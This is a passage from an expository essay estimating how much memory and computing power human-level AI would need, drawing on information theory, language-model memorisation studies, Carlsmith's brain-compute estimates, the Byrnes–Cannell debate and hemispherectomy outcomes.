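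Legg notes that the same proof works if complexity includes the time needed for each digit. A predictor that learns every sequence requiring up to a given time per digit must take about that long per digit too. This sets a minimum for speed, but again for a task at which people fail. He also proved that above some value of n, probably around 1,000, no consistent set of axioms can prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence up to complexity n, even if engineers have built one that does.

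### What a person remembers

Theory doesn't supply a number, so researchers have tried to measure how much people know. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist Rolf Landauer, who discovered the heat limit) made the best-known attempt in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to music or nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later they took tests, often multiple-choice ones that detect even vague memories. The experimenters often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material, to allow for lucky guesses. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided it by the time spent studying.

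Landauer found that people remembered close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits. A billion bits is 125 MB, about eight times the memory a 286 can address. Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and considers the estimate accurate to within an order of magnitude. Landauer (1988) titled his reply to a detailed critique *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

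Knowledge of a language takes up little of this. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 41 million. Nearly all of it is the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms, at about 300 bits each. The sound patterns of the words take another 400,000 bits, and grammar only about 700. Even the upper figure, about 5 MB, would fit in a 286. But 300 bits are only enough to distinguish a word's meaning from those of similar words. The estimate leaves out what else a person knows about the things words refer to, such as how to repair an accordion.

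Zheng and Meister estimate an upper bound on the total information a person acquires and inherits. A person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 GB. They then add the inborn information. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to encode, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 GB. They consider the genome figure a vast overestimate because only a small fraction of the bases encode genes, and not all genes are active in the brain.

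The genome figure limits only the length of the instructions for building a brain. Cells use those instructions to build a brain of about 10¹⁴ synapses, much as a short program can fill a large memory. The result also depends on the cell's chemistry, just as a program's output depends on the reference machine in Kolmogorov complexity. Still, if the figure is right, the instructions for everything innate about human intelligence fit in less than a gigabyte.

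Counting what the synapses could store gives a much higher ceiling. If each synapse can take on about 32 distinguishable strengths, it holds five bits, and 10¹⁴ of them hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or roughly 60 terabytes. Zheng and Meister call this another vast overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of strengths would make a working brain. Some researchers object that experience might shape synapses unconsciously, without passing through the 10-bit channel. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. Their visual systems adapted to a 40-degree range of angles instead of the usual 180, but describing that change takes only about two bits. This shows that a large change in wiring can carry little information, though other kinds of unconscious learning, most obviously motor skills, may carry more.

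### From 10 gigabytes to 100

Byrnes estimates that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores about 10 GB, by comparing people with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge that language models have, from grammar to celebrity gossip. He thinks engineers could compress GPT-3 to about 100 GB, and that it would still contain a hundred times more such knowledge than any person. That implies about 1 GB for a tenth of the cortex and ten times that for the whole. As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which seems high to him if anything.

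A commenter on the article objected that this nearly assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that a 2022 language model already held all the information that human-level language requires. The hundredfold ratio is also a guess, and the final figure is proportional to it.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his ceiling to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek, an American savant, supposedly knew 9,000 or more books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that their text would take about 3 GB with sensible compression. But Peek also memorised phone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows whether he stored words or images of pages.

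Zheng and Meister doubt that anyone has a photographic memory, since such people would win every memory contest. Peek's feat wouldn't necessarily require one. If a book has 500,000 characters at one bit each, 9,000 books contain 4.5 × 10⁹ bits, which a person taking in 28 bits per second could read in about five years without stopping. The feat would be remarkable because he forgot almost none of it. Most people do without such a memory, so Peek's can raise an estimate of how much a brain can hold, but not of the minimum that human-level intelligence needs.

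### How many parameters that takes

An AI model keeps its knowledge in its parameters. To measure how much they can hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random digits. These have no patterns, so a model can predict them better only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how much each model shortened a description of the data, and added data until this saving stopped growing. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no additional knowledge.

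*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) counted only facts that a model could use flexibly, such as the capital of a country, and found that models can store 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter was stored in only 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The number of parameters needed to store a body of knowledge is its size in bits divided by the number of bits each parameter can store.

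| Store of knowledge | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| English vocabulary and grammar (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 3.5 million | 6 million |
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | 10⁹ | 280 million | 500 million |
| A century at 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 billion | 15 billion |
| Byrnes's first ceiling, 10 GB | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 22 billion | 40 billion |
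| Byrnes's revised ceiling, 100 GB | 8 × 10¹¹ | 220 billion | 400 billion |
| Every synapse at 5 bits | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 140 trillion | 250 trillion |

Training on real data may use a model's storage space less efficiently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise all the facts in the public database Wikidata.

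Modest hardware such as an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, couldn't hold 10 GB of knowledge at the densities found in the two studies. That much knowledge would need 22 billion parameters at 16 bits, which take up 44 GB, or 40 billion at 8 bits, which take up 40 GB. To fit it on the card, each byte of memory would have to hold about 3.3 bits of knowledge, and in both studies a byte held about 2. A hundred gigabytes of knowledge wouldn't fit even if every bit of memory held a bit of knowledge. Byrnes says the revision hardly changes his forecast, because he had already allowed for errors of this size and expects engineers to find ways around a shortage of memory.

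These ratios describe only one family of networks and the usual way of training them, so they are not laws. An ordinary compressed file can hold close to 8 bits of information in every byte. The only strict rule is that a machine that must reproduce a billion incompressible bits needs at least a billion bits of storage somewhere.

### Trading memory for computation

A program can often save memory by computing more, or save computation by storing more. Two programs already described are at the extremes. A table of every possible conversation needs an impossible amount of memory but hardly any computation, while Legg's short predictor is tiny but needs an impossible number of steps. A practical mind would have to fall somewhere in between. We can't work out the minimum memory and the minimum speed separately and then combine them, because a single program may not achieve both.

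Cannell agrees that the brain probably contains much less than 10¹⁴ bytes of information, but his main objection to Byrnes's estimate is that this has little to do with how large an efficient circuit must be. He gives the example of storing a three-dimensional scene in a neural network. The network is very compact, but the computer has to use all of its parameters to work out what is at a single point. A tree-shaped index of the same scene takes far more memory, but the computer follows only one branch. With a million entries, a lookup can take about 20 steps instead of a million.

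In Cannell's view, the brain resembles the index and a language model resembles the compact network. The brain uses only a few of its huge number of synapses at a time, whereas a standard language model uses every parameter for every token. If so, compressing a person's knowledge into 10 GB would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Keeping the brain's larger layout would mean fetching about 10¹⁴ bytes per second from memory, which would take a hundred RTX 4090s.

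Byrnes replied that if the brain used extra synapses to save computation, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3 for a comparable amount of thinking. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations. For the brain, he assumed 10¹⁴ operations per second, with a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds on a comparable thought, or 3 × 10¹² operations. By these estimates, GPT-3 uses a tenth as many operations as the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's argument implies.

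Cannell counted about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, which makes them roughly equal. He also thinks the brain's extra synapses let it learn from less data, perhaps a hundredth of what GPT-3 needed. Byrnes finds this argument coherent but mostly wrong. Both calculations equate one pass through GPT-3 with one human thought, and nobody has a good way to check that. Cannell's general point that programs trade compactness against speed holds either way, but it is still disputed how steep the trade-off is for the kind of knowledge people have.

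Byrnes has a better argument about memory bandwidth. An RTX 4090 could read through 10 GB a hundred times per second, but a mind may not need to go through all its knowledge that often. He imagines a man who looks at a painting and is reminded of nothing until a friend mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade. Then he sees the likeness at once. If his brain had searched all its memories while he looked, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that most memories lie dormant until an active thought points to them, and a program organised the same way would fetch only a small part of its knowledge at any moment.

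He later conceded that a learner may need more room than its finished knowledge takes up. While learning, it has to keep track of many possible explanations, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one. Engineers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. A machine with enough memory to run a mind may therefore have too little for that mind to keep learning, as people do.

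### Looking things up

People don't memorize everything they use, and a test of human-level work could allow a machine the same libraries and databases that a scientist has. This wouldn't reduce the total information involved. In Legg's theorem, a reference work that a predictor consults counts as part of the predictor, which otherwise could get around the minimum by storing its knowledge elsewhere. But external storage would greatly reduce the fast memory the machine needs. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and textbooks together come to less than 2 GB, and a modern solid-state drive can find a page in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

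Outside storage also weakens the objection that the 286 has too little memory. A hard disk of the 1980s delivered about half a megabyte per second at best. Reading all of Landauer's 125 MB would take about four minutes, but fetching one page of text would take a fraction of a second, which is fast enough for a conversation if the program can identify the page it needs. The 16 MB then limits only how much the program can hold in memory at one time.

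A library can't supply the knowledge of which page to fetch or what to do with it. A beginner with a shelf of chess books still loses to a master, and looking up each step of a long argument would take too long for a machine that must work at human speed. Byrnes thinks people are better than present AI at figuring out tasks they don't know how to do, and that this ability depends little on stored information. He acknowledges the opposing view, that the ability is itself a store of generalisations from wide experience. A minimum storage estimate for a machine with a library would have to include the bits this ability takes. The genome limits the inborn part to 0.8 GB, but nobody has measured the learned part.

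## Estimates from the workings of the human brain

Physics, complexity theory and information theory have produced only very low minimums for the computing power of human-level AI. The brain gives evidence about what amounts would be enough. The most thorough study of that evidence is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts. He warns that none of his methods directly gives the smallest sufficient amount, because the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's.

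Carlsmith compares the brain to the only bridge over a river. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for a bridge there, but a builder can't tell from that count how few bricks are needed. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought that people can do so many things that, for some of them, the brain's method is probably close to the most efficient one and uses most of the brain's resources. The brain's computing power would then be close to the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith didn't investigate this, and confirming it would require a kind of lower bound that complexity theorists can rarely prove.

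The estimates are also weaker evidence than a working program would be. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough only if some program could do the brain's work on it, and nobody has such a program. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy.

### From spikes to operations

Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, where it releases chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. If the voltage rises far enough, that neuron fires its own spike. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" estimates the computation needed to model this process in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.

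He starts with about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. He assumes that a spike reaches each synapse 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. Multiplying the two gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, a rate that neurons can reach in bursts but don't have the energy to sustain on average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings also tend to favour the busiest cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

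The next input is the number of operations per synaptic event. In the simplest model it is one, because the program only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Synapses seem to store their strength with just a few bits of precision, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would do. His high figure is 100 operations. That covers an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allows 40 operations for the way a spike's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model omits. The range is therefore

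10¹³ events × 1 operation = 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹⁵ events × 100 operations = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The program also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but simulations usually update every neuron at least once per millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. For 10¹¹ neurons, that makes 10¹⁴ updates per second, about as many as there are synaptic events. How much computation each update takes depends on the model of the neuron.

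| Model of one neuron | Operations per update | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model (two equations) | 13 per millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model (flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane) | 120 per 0.1 millisecond | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network that imitates a detailed model of a neuron | 10⁷ per millisecond | 10²¹ |
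| The detailed model itself | perhaps 10¹⁰ per millisecond | perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, so he uses its 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as his high estimate for neuron firing and 10¹³ FLOP/s as his low one.

Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event for learning. Some of the changes involved in learning are slow. In one study of adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Simple rules for strengthening a synapse take perhaps three to five operations per update, and the standard way of training artificial networks takes about twice as much computation as running them. But nobody knows which rule the brain uses, and Carlsmith counts learning among his largest uncertainties.

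He expects the brain's other signals to add little to the estimate. Neuropeptides are molecules that drift between cells and act on whole groups of them. A neuron may fire several hundred times for each packet of neuropeptides it releases. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and mostly respond more slowly. Both affect behaviour, but modelling a slow signal that many cells share should take far less computation than modelling 10¹⁴ separate synapses.

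### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scale up the computing power the machine needs. Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres connect it to the rest of the brain, and he treated each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one small part of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a million detections ten times per second take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

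Researchers use the retina mainly because they know roughly what it does, and can control the light that enters and record the spikes that leave. But it may do more than detect edges. Some recent neural networks that predict the spikes of real retinal cells use at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, compared with about 1,000 instructions per second per cell in Moravec's estimate. If every output cell needed that much, the same scaling would give 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives these higher figures even less weight than the other estimates of this type. Signals also flow through the retina almost entirely in one direction, unlike in the cortex, and nobody knows whether a gram of cortex does as much computing as a gram of retina.

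Other authors have scaled up from other parts of the brain. Ray Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement. The simulation took 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Eric Drexler compared programs for recognising images, recognising speech and translating text with the brain's capacity for similar work, and concluded in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. These results fall within the range Carlsmith gets from counting spikes, but they all depend on judgements about how much of a brain region's work a program does.

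### Energy and communication

The Landauer limit implies that a 20-watt brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation it performs erases at least one bit, a computer capable of 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s could keep up with it. But a physical process can use very little energy and still take a lot of computation to model. A glass of water at rest uses none, but tracking its molecules would take an enormous number of operations. If thinking depended on a process like that, the estimate could be too low. Carlsmith thinks the brain's work is unlikely to require more than this estimate, though he doesn't consider the argument airtight.

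The actual figure is probably far below the ceiling. Aguirre, who posed the Metaculus question, has said he would be surprised if neurons weren't within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a nerve fibre uses energy all along its length to carry a spike, without erasing any information. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times the thermal energy kT. Even if it reaches 10,000 synapses and each performs one useful operation, each operation still uses at least a million kT.

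*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015), from the forecasting group AI Impacts, measures communication instead of arithmetic. It uses a benchmark in which a supercomputer builds a large network of points and links and then searches it. The score is the number of links the computer follows per second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge. Having 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives the brain an estimated 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The record holder at the time, the Sequoia supercomputer, scored 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, so the estimates for the brain ranged from roughly equal to Sequoia's score to about thirty times higher.

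AI Impacts also converted this TEPS score into 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, based on a few existing supercomputers that performed about 600 floating-point operations for each edge they could traverse. The conversion starts with nearly the same count of synaptic events as Carlsmith's method, but allows about 600 operations for each instead of 1 to 100. That ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in supercomputers. It isn't evidence of what a synapse does, so the TEPS score is more informative than the converted figure.

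After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Counting only arithmetic speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s equals about twelve RTX 4090s or half a B200 data-centre chip, and 10²¹ FLOP/s equals 500,000 B200s. Carlsmith describes the underlying numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations and stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

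### Copying the brain in more and more detail

Much higher figures appear in the literature on brain emulation, which aims to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its abilities. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed at several levels of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The levels in between include a network of spiking neurons, the electrical behaviour inside each cell and the cell's metabolism (AI Impacts, *Brain performance in FLOPS*).

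| Basis of the estimate | Amount per second |
|---|---|
| Retina, scaled up by size | 10¹⁴ instructions |
| Synaptic events, firing and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Synaptic events, at supercomputers' ratio of arithmetic to communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures |
| Emulation of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Emulation of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ FLOP |
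| Emulation of electrical behaviour inside cells | 10²² FLOP |
| Emulation of metabolism | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Emulation of single molecules | 10⁴³ FLOP |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay between spiking neurons and metabolism. The computing power required at those two levels differs by seven orders of magnitude. The participants also weren't a random sample of neuroscientists.

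Part of the gap between the estimates comes from how they count computation at synapses. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations update every synapse every millisecond, or 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second for the whole brain. If a spike arrives only once every ten seconds, 9,999 of every 10,000 updates occur without a new spike. Two researchers who agree about the brain's anatomy could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

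In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the most recent survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call the necessary level of detail an empirical question and say that researchers still poorly understand which features matter, from specific proteins to glia. They put the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, one of the simplest spiking models, at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, which comes to between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, or around 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, in line with Carlsmith's table.

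Simulations on large clusters of graphics chips have already approached the size of a human brain with simplified neurons, according to a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. These simulations don't think, because researchers lack the data to set the connections and parameters correctly. At the other extreme of detail, simulations of individual atoms usually cover only billionths of a second, or a few millionths on the best machines. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

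A machine can do human work without emulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. That would be a serious failure in a copy of a particular person, but human-level AI needs only a person's abilities, not their memories. Emulation has to meet a stricter standard, so estimates for it overstate the computing power that human-level AI needs, unless intelligence depends on the extra detail that emulation reproduces.

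### How much a single neuron computes

The most important scientific disagreement behind these figures is about dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's input. Simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body, which adds the signals up. But real dendrites can produce their own spikes, and inputs on the same branch can affect one another.

In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. This took a seven-layer network using about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaled up to the whole brain, that is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities would take that much. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer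 was enough.

Carlsmith takes this seriously as evidence for high estimates but doesn't consider it strong on its own. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought someone might find a smaller network that works as well. A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer we may need to forecast it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. If one did, the case for high estimates would be much stronger.

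Dario Amodei, then another adviser on the study and now Anthropic's chief executive, gave an argument that active dendrites add little computation. Dendrites branch like trees, so each branch can work only on the inputs that reach it. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation, and turning the sum into an output takes ten. A neuron without active dendrites then needs 1,010 operations. If the inputs are split among ten branches that each add up 100 of them and transform the result, the branches need 1,100 operations and the cell body another 20, for a total of 1,120. This is only 11% more operations, and the neuron can compute more interesting things. Even with one branch per input, the total would be only about eleven times that of a neuron without active dendrites.

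The argument is weaker when synapses need no computation between spikes, as in Carlsmith's budget. If each of a neuron's 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, the neuron receives about one spike per millisecond. A program that recalculates 100 branches every millisecond would then use far more computation on branches than on spikes, and the total could rise by a factor of 100 or more. A more efficient program might recalculate a branch only when its input changes, but nobody has shown that this would preserve everything that matters.

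Small circuits provide some evidence that simple models can capture what neurons do. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions appears to carry out a calculation with logarithms and multiplication, which a computer could do directly without modelling the cell's chemistry. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals produce a steady rhythm, which stays nearly the same across very different settings of their synapses and membranes. These successes may be unrepresentative, however. Researchers have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still have no simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A lack of computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

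More data may not be enough to settle the dispute. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s in which they could observe and change everything. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out how the chip processes information. Because so little is established, estimates depend heavily on where a researcher puts the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out.

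### Byrnes's case for a gaming PC

Byrnes accepts most of Carlsmith's method but uses lower inputs. He thinks the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. He traces the higher count of 10¹⁵ to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounds up several times and assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He prefers an average of 0.1 spikes per second, though he allows for up to 1. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, and he counts one operation for each.

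Byrnes thinks even one operation may be an overestimate. In a simplified version of one theory of dendrites, synapses form clusters of ten, and a branch produces a spike only if all ten synapses in some cluster are active at once. A program could model this with yes-or-no logic, which takes much less computation than floating-point arithmetic. Byrnes strongly suspects that dendrites also do other things, so he treats this only as a suggestive example.

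Byrnes expects the largest saving to come from not simulating neurons at all. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares simulating them to multiplying two numbers by simulating a calculator instead of multiplying them directly. Detailed simulation can take so much computation that in 2011 even the fastest computers couldn't run a transistor-by-transistor simulation of Pong, a video game from 1972, at normal speed. Byrnes guesses that programmers who understood the brain's learning method and wrote it directly for a chip would need about a hundredth of the computation, but he says he gives no justification for this factor. He also thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is mainly a workaround for slow nerve signals. A chip, whose signals travel much faster, might not need an equivalent.

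Byrnes therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 performs slightly less, at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If his factor of 100 is right, the true requirement would be around 10¹² FLOP/s or lower, and the card could do far more arithmetic than necessary.

This is the main basis for his estimates of a 75% chance that a gaming PC with that card would be enough, and an 85% chance for a top gaming PC of 2033 running at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates are for an AI that matches von Neumann's ability at science, after people have spent about three years making it more efficient, so the first human-level AI could need far more computing power.

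David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, disagreed about how much computation learning requires. He assumes that each small compartment of a neuron contains about ten quantities that influence one another and change about 100 times per second, which gives his estimate of 1,000 operations per second for each synapse. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 gaming cards. The changes within compartments may be too slow to affect a neuron's immediate behavior, but they could still matter for what it learns. Byrnes thinks that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve the kind of learning that would need this extra computation. Neither has direct measurements to support his figure.

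### Why the same count runs badly on a graphics card

Even if Byrnes's count of operations is right, a graphics card may be unable to perform them efficiently. It is fastest when multiplying full tables of numbers, but a neuron in the cortex connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, so a table of these connections would be mostly zeros. In a reply to Byrnes, Cannell estimated that the card would need at least 10¹⁵ table entries to represent 10¹⁴ real connections. Processing 10¹⁵ entries 100 times per second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

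A program could avoid this waste by looking up only the synapses that receive a spike. But then it would have to fetch a separate piece of data from memory for almost every operation, leaving most of the card's arithmetic units idle. This is why Cannell estimates that the brain's layout would take the bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s. At one byte each, the 10¹⁴ synapses would also take up 100 terabytes, the memory of about 4,000 such cards.

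An engineer who designs AI hardware reached a similar conclusion in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times per second, or 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. About 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could do that much arithmetic at their maximum speed, but storing the 68 terabytes of connection strengths would take about 960 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. He estimated that the whole system would cost perhaps $50 million.

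Experience with brain simulations supports these objections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain. Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store all the synapses in a large brain simulation, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

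Byrnes replies that a program need not represent each neuron or synapse. Hundreds of thousands of small patches in the visual cortex each seem to learn separately how to detect edges in their own part of the visual field. A program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Existing AI models for language, speech and vision are also hundreds to many thousands of times smaller than 68 terabytes. His low estimate of how much knowledge the brain stores is another reason to expect a compact program.

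This reply answers the objection to simulating the brain's wiring on one card, but it also weakens the evidence for Byrnes's figure. If his inputs are right, the brain uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events per second spread over 10¹⁴ synapses. The brain isn't an example of a program small enough for a gaming card, so it doesn't show that such a program could work with as few operations. Byrnes may still be right that the smaller program would need even fewer.

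### What evolution may have found

People who expect machines to become far more efficient than the brain often argue that evolution selected only weakly for skill at science or programming. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Byrnes roughly estimates that such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could be far better at it than people are. But he was very unsure how much more of the brain's capacity science uses than chess does.

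Others think engineers will struggle to match the brain's efficiency, because evolution has tested brain designs over millions of lifetimes and may have filled them with finely tuned machinery that programmers would need a long time to reproduce. Byrnes mostly rejects this, since he thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. But he also doesn't expect engineers to find a fundamentally better design. When people suggest new ways to organise an intelligent system, he usually finds that the brain already works that way or has a better method. He expects dropping irrelevant abilities such as smell to reduce the computing power needed by perhaps a factor of two.

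He still considers a missed discovery the most likely reason for his estimate to be too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. AI researchers might overlook a principle that saves the brain several orders of magnitude of computation, build human-level AI anyway by using more hardware, and still not have found the principle a few years later. Next he lists problems that nobody has thought of, and then the possibility that his memory argument is flawed and a mind really needs 10 to 100 terabytes. He gives less weight to the possibility that researchers will keep using a needlessly complicated algorithm of which only one small part is necessary. Something similar happened with language models, which combined attention with other components until researchers found in 2017 that most of those components were unnecessary.

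Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after reading Cannell's criticism of a draft, and said in June 2024 that they still roughly matched his beliefs. If engineers miss one of the ways the brain saves computation, human-level AI may need machines much larger than a gaming PC for years, even though the brain shows that a more efficient design exists.

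## What small and damaged brains show

Carlsmith and Byrnes base their estimates on a whole, healthy brain. Some people manage with much less brain tissue because of surgery, a stroke or a fault in early development. If someone with half a brain can do ordinary human work, then half a brain's computation is enough for that work, whatever the right figure for a whole brain is.

### Living with one hemisphere

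When severe epilepsy starts in one half of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, surgeons sometimes remove that half or cut its connections to the rest. The operation is a hemispherectomy, and most patients are children. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, tested patients on average five years after surgery. Their scores depended mainly on the disease. The average IQ was 73 for children with Rasmussen syndrome, an inflammation of one hemisphere, 78 for those with strokes or malformed blood vessels, and 37 for those whose cortex had developed abnormally. (The population average is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.)

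Most of the children seem to have lost little from the operation itself. Among the 53 tested before and after surgery, scores changed by less than 15 points in 34, fell in 11 and rose in 8. The diseased hemisphere was probably contributing little by then, and its seizures may have been harming the healthy one.

| Study | People | Age at surgery | Measured intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsifer and colleagues | 71 | 7.2 on average | Averages of 73, 78 and 37, depending on the disease |
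| Kliemann and colleagues | 6 | 3 months to 11 years | Verbal 91–118, perceptual 72–95 |
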